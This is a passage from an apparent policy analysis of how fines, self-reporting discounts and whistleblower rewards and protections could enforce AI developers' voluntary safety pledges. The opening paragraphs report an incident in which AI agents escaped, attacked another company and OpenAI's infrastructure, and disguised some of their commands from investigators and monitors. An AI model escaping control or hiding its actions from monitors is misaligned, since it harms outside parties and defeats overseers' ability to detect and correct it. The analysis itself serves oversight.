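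The public learned of this intrusion because the agents attacked another company, which noticed. They also targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure, and if they had stopped there, outsiders would probably have had nothing to find. Detecting such incidents depends almost entirely on the developer's own monitoring. If OpenAI had to pay $25 billion for every escape its monitors recorded, it would have a strong reason to monitor fewer tests.

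OpenAI has instead announced more monitoring and a central incident-response process. These plans are encouraging, but OpenAI made them under laws with far smaller penalties, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if each discovery could cost it billions. More monitoring will also help only if the records are reliable. Hochberg reports that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, although OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its monitors use.

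### A lower penalty for developers that report themselves

As a remedy, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed in 1994 to charge a party that reports its own violation slightly less than the penalty it would expect if it stayed silent. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection. A violator that stays silent faces an expected penalty of $100. If it can report itself and pay $99 instead, it will, and the threat deters almost as well as before.

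A sanction of $25 billion leaves no room for such a discount in the running example. The expected penalty is $500 million, the same as the gain, so a developer that skipped its tests and reported itself for $499 million would keep $1 million. A slightly larger sanction solves this problem. At $26 billion the expected penalty is $520 million, and the regulator could charge $510 million for a report. After a breach, a developer would save $10 million on average by reporting it. But a developer that planned to break its pledge and then report itself would lose $10 million, so it would do better to keep the pledge. In general, if R is the payment for a reported breach, it must satisfy

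g ≤ R < pF

If R is less than the gain, the discount becomes a licence to breach. If R is more than the expected penalty, nobody reports.

The discount also has to end before an investigation begins. Suppose a developer could wait until investigators arrived, then report itself and pay $510 million. If investigators arrived 2% of the time, the developer would pay about $10 million on average for a breach worth $500 million. An offer that expires soon after the developer discovers the breach would prevent this, but the regulator would then have to establish when the developer discovered it.

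Polinsky and Shavell point out that when violators report themselves early, the authorities no longer need to identify them and prove the case, and a violator that dislikes risk can exchange a small chance of an enormous fine for a certain, smaller payment. An early report may also help limit the damage. Their example is a toxic leak, which is easier to contain if the authorities know about it early. Similarly, a regulator that learned of a skipped safety test could have it run before the model did any harm.

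A discount of $10 million may be too small to make a developer look for breaches, however. Suppose an internal audit costs $5 million and finds a breach by staff one time in ten. The discount then saves the developer only $1 million per audit on average. Cutting the penalty for a reported breach to $470 million would cover the cost of the audit, but executives could then order a breach, report it and keep $30 million. Raising the sanction for unreported breaches to $28 billion would be better. The expected penalty for staying silent would rise to $560 million, while reporting would still cost $510 million, so an audit would save $5 million on average, enough to cover its cost. Any breaches that the audits prevented would be a further benefit.

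Arlen and Kraakman favour a similar arrangement, in which a company faces high penalties but owes less if it monitors its staff, investigates suspicions and reports what it finds. A company that did all of this would still owe a substantial penalty for a violation. The lower penalty for reporting also gives employees less reason to think that their employer would keep quiet about a breach to protect itself. But courts have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough, and if they accept a token effort, companies will do no more than that.

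Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes, but Arlen and Kraakman concluded in 1997 that the guidelines did not give companies enough reason to monitor, investigate and report. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explains that prosecutors often need a company's evidence to convict the individuals responsible, and that automatic liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate". The publication credits her work with preparing the way for deferred prosecution agreements, which let Boeing and other companies avoid conviction.

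They also warn against paying companies to report their own employees, since a company might encourage misconduct to profit from both the offence and the report. A developer that reports itself should therefore always pay a penalty, and for a deliberate breach the penalty should at least equal what it gained.

Self-reporting will not work for every developer. One that thinks its chance of detection is 1% expects to lose $260 million by staying silent under a $26 billion sanction, so it will not pay $510 million to report. Developers that are better at hiding breaches therefore have less reason to report them. At a 2% chance of detection, a developer with only $10 billion expects to lose at most $200 million by staying silent, and any payment low enough to attract a report would let it keep most of its gain. Under California's $1 million limit, a developer with the same chance of detection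 would report only if it cost less than $20,000. A report could also lead to investor lawsuits and fines in other countries, which the regulator offering the discount could not prevent.

### Fewer promises and vaguer ones

A developer can avoid the penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge by not making one. Let V be the value of the pledge to the developer, which may come from customers, job applicants or the goodwill of regulators, and let c be the cost of keeping it. A developer that intends to keep its pledge also risks punishment by mistake, at an expected cost of qF. It will make the pledge only if

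V ≥ c + qF

In the running example, a developer without a pledge could openly skip the tests and earn $500 million, so keeping the pledge costs it $500 million. Suppose the pledge is worth $700 million. The developer will then accept up to $200 million in expected wrongful fines. If courts wrongly fine 0.5% of developers that keep their pledges, the fine can be as high as $40 billion before the developer withdraws. After allowing for these mistakes, a fine of about $33 billion is enough to deter a breach. A fine between about $33 billion and $40 billion therefore deters the breach without driving the developer away.

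This range disappears if courts make more mistakes. If q is 1%, a fine must be at least $50 billion to deter a breach but no more than $20 billion to keep the developer from withdrawing. A fine that does both exists only if

q ≤ p(1 − c/V)

when the cost of keeping the pledge equals the gain from breaking it. With these figures, q can be no higher than about 0.57%, so courts can punish an innocent developer at most two-sevenths as often as a guilty one.

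Developers could also avoid the penalty by making vague pledges, and customers might not notice the difference. With a $33 billion fine and a q of 0.5%, a precise pledge leaves the developer only about $33 million better off than no pledge. The developer would prefer a vague promise that required nothing and carried no risk of punishment if it earned $50 million in goodwill.

Driving some developers away from pledging can be useful. Without a penalty, the developer could make the pledge, collect the $700 million and secretly skip the tests. A large fine discourages such false promises, so the public learns more from the pledges that remain. An open refusal is also better than a secret breach, because customers and legislators can respond to a refusal.

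Developers have already loosened their commitments without any threat of large fines. Anthropic's current policy is less binding than earlier versions appeared to be. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Two months later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These changes show that developers revise pledges when their circumstances or priorities change, but not how many more they would drop under heavy penalties, although a fine would clearly add to the cost of keeping a firm promise in place.

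Legislators can make it harder for developers to withdraw by requiring a safety framework, as California does, but a developer can still leave out the promises it is most likely to break. A law that specified the minimum tests would prevent this, but it would replace voluntary pledges with ordinary regulation. A government could instead raise V by buying AI services only from developers that made precise pledges.

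### A model of voluntary commitments with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the choice between committing to safety and staying free to take risks. Two developers race through an average of 100 rounds of work. In each round, a developer can work safely, which has a cost and moves it forward at a speed of 1, or unsafely, which is free and faster (1.5 in the main examples). The winner takes a large prize, but if it ignored safety, it may suffer a disaster and lose all its earnings.

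With these speeds, developers in the model choose safety without any sanctions if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, they would do better as a group by being safe, but competition pushes each of them to take risks. Below 33%, fast, unsafe development is better for the group as well in the model.

Before the race, the two developers can commit to safety, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then acts unsafely loses speed as a punishment, while one that refused to commit faces no penalty. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose the punishment, but a developer that punishes its rival also slows itself down. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy the strategies that earned the most.

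When the risk of disaster was low, most developers refused to commit and openly took risks. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy was to make a commitment, keep it and punish rivals that broke theirs. Han and colleagues compared this with a system that punished all unsafe development, whether or not the developer had promised to avoid it. Voluntary commitments left developers more freedom when the risk was low. In the middle range, they also reduced unsafe behaviour when punishing a rival harmed the developer that did it, though some developers still made false commitments. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, but a smaller penalty worked less well in the middle range.

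In this model, a developer gains little by refusing to commit, because developers that honour commitments take risks unless their rival has committed too. The main benefit of pledging is therefore the other developer's restraint. Real developers may gain much less from each other's pledges, especially if competition law makes them reluctant to agree on restraint.

The model's definition of low risk is also hard to accept as a guide to policy. In the model, a disaster destroys the winner's earnings but harms nobody outside the race, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If disasters also harmed the public, unsafe development would be worth punishing at much lower levels of risk, even if the developer had never promised to avoid it.

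Han and colleagues also assume that enforcers punish a committed developer whenever it acts unsafely and never when it keeps its word. Their stronger penalty cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the developer falls behind a careful rival. If enforcers caught only 2% of unsafe rounds and each detection slowed the developer for one round, its average speed would be 1.48, and it would still move almost 50% faster than a rival that ran every test.

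## How whistleblower rewards raise the odds of detection

Outsiders rarely discover a skipped safety test, but the engineers who should have run it know at once. If a reward persuaded some of them to report the breach, a sanction much smaller than the $25 billion in the running example could deter it.

### What an insider weighs before reporting

An employee who reports her employer may lose her job, her shares in the company and her friends at work. She may also feel that she did the right thing. Let s be the chance that her report leads to a sanction, B the reward, L her expected loss, and M the value in money that she places on acting rightly. She reports if

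sB > L − M

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) applies a similar rule to people who sue over fraud against the US government. Their reward is a share of the money recovered, so they are more likely to act against large frauds and frauds they can prove. Good evidence raises the chance of winning and lowers the cost of the case.

Suppose an engineer expects to lose pay, shares and friendships worth $10 million to her if she reports, and would give up $1 million for a clear conscience. If her report has a 20% chance of success, the reward must be more than $45 million for reporting to be worthwhile to her.

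Usually several people know about a breach. If n people know, and each has an independent probability r of making a report that leads to a sanction, the chance of detection is

p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 20 engineers know about a breach and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of detection is about 2%. If a reward raises each engineer's chance of reporting to 1.4%, the chance of detection rises to about 25%, and the minimum sanction needed to deter the breach falls from $25 billion to $2 billion. A developer with $10 billion in assets could pay only the smaller sum.

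In practice, colleagues do not decide independently whether to report. They have seen the same evidence, so if one report fails for lack of proof, the next will probably fail too. They also share an opinion of the regulator and fear the same boss. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the mood in the company keeps everyone from reporting, and a 20% chance that each engineer has a 7.1% chance of reporting. The average for each engineer is still 1.4%, but p is only about 15%, and the sanction has to be $3.2 billion. Colleagues may also wait for someone else to take the risk. Paying only the first person to report gives each of them a reason to hurry, but it also lowers the reward each can expect.

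### Givati's theory of the best reward

Becker assumed that governments learn about offences by paying investigators. Givati (2015), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, points out that employees, neighbours or relatives of the offender nearly always know about the offence already. A reward, like a fine, only transfers money, whereas investigators use up resources. In his model, an employer decides whether to break the law and an employee decides whether to report it. Reporting carries a personal burden for the employee, who can also make a false report that sometimes succeeds.

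Givati (2017) explains in *Of Snitches and Riches* that the best reward is higher if the offender's gain is large relative to the sanction, if reporting harms the employee more, or if true reports often fail. By this reasoning, young employees of a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers about to retire, because they have more of their careers to lose. Givati also reaches the odd conclusion that the reward should rise when false reports are more likely to succeed.

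A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose one employee knows whether the developer ran its tests, and her cost of reporting is equally likely to be anything between zero and C. A true report succeeds with probability s and a false one with probability f. If the developer skipped the tests, she reports when sB is more than her cost, which has a probability of sB/C. The report then succeeds with probability s, so the chance of detection p is s²B/C. By the same steps, the false-sanction probability q is f²B/C. The deterrence condition that allows for mistakes, (p − q)F ≥ g, then becomes

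B ≥ gC / [(s² − f²)F]

In one example, a breach yields a $500 million gain, the sanction is $2 billion, and whistleblowers face personal costs of up to $20 million. If true reports succeed 80% of the time and false ones 10%, the reward must be at least $7.9 million to deter the breach. If false reports succeed 40% of the time, the minimum rises to $10.4 million. The larger reward attracts more false reports, but it increases true reports by more.

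In the second case, an employee of a developer that keeps its pledge has a 21% chance of falsely accusing it, and the developer's expected loss from wrongful sanctions is $167 million, compared with about $8 million in the first case. Givati finds that the best policy is to offer no reward and tolerate the violations if false reports succeed often enough, or if employees would lose too much by reporting. If false reports rarely succeed, rewards are better than investigators.

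Honest developers would still be better off with a moderate number of successful false reports than with rare, enormous fines. If rewards raised p to 25% and q to 5%, the minimum sanction would be $2.5 billion, and a compliant developer would expect to lose $125 million. With p at 2% and q at 0.5%, those figures were $33 billion and $167 million.

Courts can punish people who lie to collect a reward. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino write that false reports have not been a major problem in several American reward programmes. Their model supports larger rewards where employers retaliate severely, and tougher penalties for fraudulent reports to accompany them. They think reward programmes will fail in countries whose courts make too many mistakes.

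### Small fines make small rewards

American programmes usually pay a percentage of the money collected, so any limit on the fine also limits the reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays 10% to 30%. The table applies those shares to the maximum penalties in several AI laws and bills, with a 20% chance that a report succeeds.

| Maximum penalty | Reward | Expected reward |
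|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, one violation) | $100,000–$300,000 | $20,000–$60,000 |
| $3 million (RAISE Act or SB 315, one later violation) | $300,000–$900,000 | $60,000–$180,000 |
| $365 million (FRONTIER Act, breach lasting one year) | $37 million–$110 million | $7 million–$22 million |
| $1.5 billion (EU AI Act, $50 billion turnover) | $150 million–$450 million | $30 million–$90 million |

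*Illustrative figures, which apply the SEC's percentages to penalties under other laws.*

The engineer who stands to lose $9 million by reporting, after allowing for her conscience, would report for a share of the EU fine but not for a share of either state fine. Her reward also falls if the developer pays less than the full fine. If prosecutors settle for a fifth of it, she gets a fifth of the reward, and if the developer lacks the assets to pay, she may get nothing.

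Percentage rewards also conflict with Givati's theory, which calls for higher rewards when the sanction is small relative to the gain. A legislature could pay the engineer $45 million from public funds even if the fine was only $1 million. But when the reward B is larger than the fine F, an offender and an informer who trust each other can profit from fraud. The developer could break its pledge, have an employee report it, pay the $1 million fine and secretly share the $45 million with her. A low cap on fines therefore also limits how much a government can safely pay for information.

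A reward below the fine has the opposite weakness, because the developer can afford to outbid it. Suppose the fine is $2 billion and the reward is 10%, or $200 million. With a 20% chance of success, the engineer expects $40 million, for a net gain of $31 million from reporting. The developer could pay her slightly more than $31 million to stay silent. But if 20 engineers know, it must pay them about $620 million in total, more than it gained from the breach. It must also trust each of them to conceal the bribe.

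### Whether money weakens conscience

People who report wrongdoing often have moral reasons, and some critics fear that a reward would make them feel like mercenaries. In the insider's rule, M would fall when B is offered. If the engineer lost all $1 million of her moral satisfaction, the reward needed to make her report would rise only from $45 million to $50 million. But if the reward were $300,000, worth $60,000 on average, the same loss would make her less likely to report than if she had been offered nothing.

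Experiments suggest that rewards can backfire when they are small. Gneezy and Rustichini found in 2000 that students paid a tiny sum for each correct test answer did worse than unpaid students, while those paid more did better. In Feldman and Lobel's experimental surveys on reporting misconduct, money mattered most when people did not see the misconduct as very wrong. When they did, a low reward could discourage reporting.

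In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo report a laboratory experiment in which employees could expose a law-breaking manager. Rewards made employees more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting social approval or disapproval. Letting the public judge whistleblowers encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm, but discouraged it when the public did not. Public judgment could therefore discourage reports of broken AI safety pledges, because a skipped test usually has no visible victim.

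Moral motives also persist in real cases where large rewards are available. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, cite research on people who sued drug companies for a share of the proceeds and who said their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, though people may describe their own motives generously. On this evidence, a reward worth tens of millions of dollars would probably attract far more reports than it discouraged, but a share of a $1 million fine might not.

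### Lawsuits under the False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the government during the Civil War, and strengthened its rewards in 1986. A person who knows of a false claim for federal money can sue on the government's behalf. The government can then join the case or leave it to the whistleblower's lawyers. A defendant may have to pay up to three times the amount of the false claims. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joins, and 25% to 30% if it does not. The Act would cover a skipped safety test only if the developer charged the government for something while falsely claiming to have run the test.

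Whistleblowers filed 979 suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2024 and almost 1,300 in fiscal 2025. The government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the Act in fiscal 2025, including money from cases it began itself.

Most whistleblowers who sue receive nothing. Leder-Luis obtained Justice Department records on 5,967 completed suits, more than half about healthcare. Of the healthcare suits, 35.7% recovered any money. The average settlement was $22.7 million, but half of the settlements were for $1.5 million or less, and the median payment to whistleblowers was $250,000 per case. The median suit took 2.6 years. A highly paid engineer would therefore need to expect an unusually large recovery for suing to make financial sense.

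Casey and Niblett argue that making whistleblowers bear the cost of a failed lawsuit discourages people with weak information from filing. In their model, higher costs and lower rewards can often improve enforcement.

### Tips to the SEC

The SEC's programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, requires much less of the whistleblower. She sends in a tip, and the agency investigates and brings any case. She can claim an award if her original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. A single maximum fine under California's SB 53 would fall just short of that threshold.

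The SEC is receiving more tips, though the total is misleading. The agency received about 27,000 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* puts the number from everyone else at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, so tips from other people rose by roughly a third in 2025, to about 15,000. The two people's tips illustrate Casey and Niblett's point about costs, since they could hardly have filed 12,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act.

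SEC whistleblower awards have fallen steeply. They totalled $600 million in fiscal 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News in *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*, and more than $255 million in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and issued final orders denying awards to 275. One large case can distort these totals, as in 2023, when a single award of $279 million made up almost half of the total. But the SEC has also changed. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, points to a 17% cut in staff and new enforcement priorities. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) suggests that officials are examining claims more strictly.

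Whistleblowers often wait years for a decision and then for the money. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid out $170 million, almost three times what it awarded, because it was still paying awards from earlier years. Its staff also made 82 preliminary recommendations for awards, so some of the fall in awards may reverse, but the report does not give the number of claims still waiting. One whistleblower who had saved investigators a lot of time received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money when it made the final order. Insiders who read these figures will lower their estimates of s, so the same percentage reward will persuade fewer of them to report.

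The SEC's whistleblower programme has rules against some kinds of abuse. In fiscal 2025 the agency reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, which discourages people from letting a fraud grow to increase their award. It reduced four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and it barred five people from the programme for frivolous claims. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from contacting the agency.

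### Evidence that rewards expose more fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

The study's most useful evidence on rewards is its comparison between industries. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere, and the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other features of the industries. In the 2007 version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales reported that the rewards did not lead to more frivolous suits.

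These percentages are shares of the frauds that were detected, so they do not directly show that more frauds were detected. If everyone other than employees exposed frauds at the same rate in healthcare as in other industries, healthcare employees would have exposed about 4.3 times as many frauds as employees elsewhere, and the total exposed would have been 46% higher. A 46% increase would raise a 2% chance of detection to 2.9% and cut the sanction needed in the running example to about $17 billion. If the 2% came entirely from insiders, as it might for a skipped test, the same increase in employee reports would raise it to 8.5% and cut the sanction to $5.9 billion. This rough extrapolation suggests that a reward like that of the False Claims Act might leave the chance of detection well below the 25% needed for a $2 billion sanction.

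In the same study, 82% of the whistleblowers whose names became public said their employer had fired them, forced them out or greatly changed their duties. Successful plaintiffs under the False Claims Act in the sample collected $46.7 million on average, which could make up for a ruined career. But their cases were against very large companies, and the typical payment under the Act is far smaller. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that a 2002 law protecting employees who report fraud changed how many did so.

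### Evidence that rewards deter

Detection matters because it discourages later breaches. Leder-Luis measured this effect in the Medicare health insurance programme. He chose four groups of successful whistleblower lawsuits, each about one kind of improper billing. For each group, he combined other kinds of medical spending into a comparison series that had grown in the same way as the spending at issue before the lawsuits. He used the gap between the two afterwards to estimate how much fraud the lawsuits prevented.

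The government saved about $18.9 billion over five years, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements. The savings came from everyone who had billed in the disputed way, including companies that nobody had sued. Running the whistleblower system cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018.

Leder-Luis selected the largest successful cases for which he had data, and they make up only about 7% of healthcare settlements, so the typical lawsuit probably saves less. He also estimates the effect of these lawsuits without comparing Medicare to a system that has no rewards. Enforcement is also easier in Medicare than in AI safety. Once a whistleblower has explained a billing trick, officials can look for it in every hospital's claims, and hospitals know this. Exposing one AI developer's skipped test does not let officials see whether its rivals ran theirs, although it may make the rivals'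 executives more nervous about their own staff.

The Dodd-Frank rewards are harder to study because they applied to almost all public companies at once. Berger and Lee found a comparison group in companies that already faced similar rewards. Some states have their own False Claims Acts, which can reward people who expose fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund has invested. If the new programme deterred fraud, it should have changed behaviour most at companies that those laws did not already cover. Berger and Lee found that it reduced the risk of accounting fraud at those companies by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*

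They measured that risk with scores based on suspicious patterns in a company's accounts. The scores can reflect fraud that nobody has detected, but a lower score is not proof of less fraud. The result is good evidence that executives respond when their employees gain a reason to report them. Even if fraud itself fell by 22%, most of it would remain.

### Fear of betrayal among price fixers

A reward can deter a breach even if nobody ever claims it, because people who break a rule together have to trust one another. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) studied this in price-fixing experiments with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome, who played in pairs as competing firms. Each pair could discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. A cartel had a 10% chance of detection in each round, and detection led to a fine of 200 points for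 each firm. Either firm could also report the cartel, before or after learning the price the other had charged.

Without enforcement, 96% of pairs had a cartel in an average round. Fines reduced this to 58%. The share was 26% under leniency, where a firm paid no fine if it alone reported the cartel, and 23% when that firm also received its partner's fine as a reward. With rewards, participants reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round the cartels formed. Of the three policies, only rewards brought average prices significantly below their level without enforcement.

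Two partners could have cheated the reward scheme by taking turns reporting each other, but no pair did. Some participants seem to have invited partners into cartels in order to betray them. More firms tried to form cartels under rewards than under leniency. An employee could similarly encourage a breach and then report it for the reward, which is a good reason to pay less to people who took part.

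The second experiment varied the fine and the odds of detection. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2011), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had 256 students in Rome play a similar game. With leniency and a fine of 1,000 points, attempts to form cartels were almost 50 percentage points less common than with no enforcement. The authority never detected anything itself, but the students feared that they would report each other. Adding a 2% chance of detection reduced attempts by only another 2.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Cutting the fine to 200 points and raising the chance of detection to 10% kept the expected fine the same, but attempts rose by 9.3 percentage points.

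Without leniency, the 2% chance of detection had a larger effect, reducing attempts by 16 points. The heavy fine at 2% also deterred more students than the light one at 10%, which suggests that severe penalties could work at the odds in the running example. But the heavy fine had some effect even when detection was impossible and reporting earned no leniency, perhaps because it reminded students that price fixing was illegal, a reminder that a company's lawyers would not need.

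An executive who orders 20 engineers to skip a test has the same problem of trust. If the sanction is $1 billion, the $500 million breach pays only if she is more than 96.6% sure of each engineer's silence. At $2 billion, she must be more than 98.6% sure. A firm in a cartel can escape its own fine by reporting. But engineers seldom face a fine, so leniency alone gives them little reason to come forward, and the reward has to provide one.

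### Telling fewer people

Executives who fear being reported can withhold information from their staff. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager who discovers a safety flaw decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. Managers share what they know when rewards are moderate but say less when rewards are very large, and serious problems may then go unrepaired.

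Rewards can also change what employees tell their managers. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* summarises research concluding that internal reports become more common as outside rewards grow, but then rarer. Proving a case to a regulator takes stronger evidence than alerting a manager, so an employee who hopes for an award may spend months collecting documents while the harm continues. The SEC can pay more to people who used their company's own reporting system. Under a Justice Department pilot programme begun in 2024, a company can still seek to avoid prosecution if it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, even if the whistleblower went to prosecutors first.

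Secrecy lowers n, the number of people in the detection formula who could expose a breach. If only five engineers know about the skipped tests and each has the same 1.4% chance of exposing them, the probability of detection, p, falls from 25% to about 7%, and the minimum sanction rises from $2 billion to $7.2 billion. A pledge can counter this by requiring the developer to send its test results to many employees. Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports, for example, are to go to 200 or more people. If those people could recognise a missing test, p would reach 25% with only a 0.14% chance that each would successfully report it.

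## Reward and protection laws for insiders at AI developers

An engineer who reports that her employer skipped a promised safety test can already get some legal protection if the company retaliates, but she can seldom get a reward. Most laws written for AI insiders offer only protection, which reduces what she expects to lose by reporting but doesn't give her a financial reason to do it.

The engineer in the earlier example expected to lose $10 million by reporting and needed a reward of more than $45 million, because her report had only a 20% chance of success. If the law compensated her for half of her loss, a reward of just over $20 million would be enough. She would report without any reward only if the law covered more than 90% of the loss, because following her conscience was worth $1 million to her.

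Two U.S. Senate bills take these different approaches. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI workers who report dangers but would not pay them. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would pay people who expose the smuggling of AI chips. The table compares both bills with laws already in force.

| Law or bill | Status | Does it protect a report of a skipped test? | Reward |
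|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Yes, if skipping the test broke a law | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, for safety staff, if the developer's framework required the test | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force for the AI Act | Yes, if the AI Act required the test | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Only if skipping it broke federal law or left a serious danger | None |
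| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Bill, passed by the Senate | No | 10–30% of the fine collected |
| SEC programme | In force | Only if the developer misled investors | 10–30% of the money collected |

### Protection in California and Europe

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies. The section forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any law, either to the government or within the company. When LawAI wrote this, California had not yet enacted SB 53, and skipping a safety test usually broke no law. Section 1102.5 should now protect any employee who reports that a large developer skipped a test in its SB 53 framework, but not one who reports a breach of a purely voluntary policy.

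SB 53 also protects some reports of danger when nobody has broken the law, but only if the employee's job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the Act lists. LawAI criticised a similar list in an earlier draft for leaving out dangers such as a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final list does not seem to include that danger either.

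A harsher account in the San Francisco Public Press, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Act requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. This is useful when senior managers do not know about a breach, but if they ordered it and only five engineers know, they will soon work out who complained.

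In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report such breaches. Ganz and Koch note that the Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. They consider such deadlines important because people who expect no action tend to stay silent.

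An engineer in San Francisco can report through the European channel, but if her employer fires her, she will probably have to rely on American law. She would also receive no share of any fine that resulted from her report, which could exceed $1 billion.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. They could report to regulators, Congress or a manager with the power to act. Workers who proved retaliation would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages. No employment contract could waive these rights.

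The bill would also cover any security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. An engineer could therefore report a broken promise to guard model weights without proving that the company had violated a law. A report of a skipped test would have a weaker claim to protection, because SB 53 is a state law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend adding state AI laws to the bill for this reason.

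They also want to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. Under the current draft, the engineer might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. Another gap is that the bill would probably not protect outside evaluators if a developer retaliated against them. A researcher at an organisation such as METR may see strong evidence that a developer has misreported its tests, but she works for that organisation, which the developer may not be paying.

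Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Under the bill, a worker would need to show only that her report contributed to the employer's decision. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise.

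The bill sets no fine for retaliation, so a company that retaliated would have to pay only the worker. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could then be fined up to $500 million for firing an engineer who reported a skipped test, which is 500 times the maximum fine under SB 53 for skipping that test.

Congress has not passed the bill. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

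However, an amendment can easily stall. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists dozens of amendments to the defence bill that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", which means they await a vote that may never come. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October, only a committee had passed the Senate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

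### Equity, confidentiality agreements and visas

AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, so employees who lose their jobs for reporting a breach can lose much of their pay in equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. If a court doubled only the cash part, an engineer would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work, which is about her full pay, with little or nothing extra for the harm to her career. Ganz and Koch say courts would probably count lost equity too, but Gitau and colleagues warn that the law on unvested shares is unsettled.

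The insider also owns shares in the company she is reporting. If she holds $10 million in shares and the news cuts their price by 10%, she loses $1 million even if her employer doesn't retaliate, and laws against retaliation don't compensate her for that loss.

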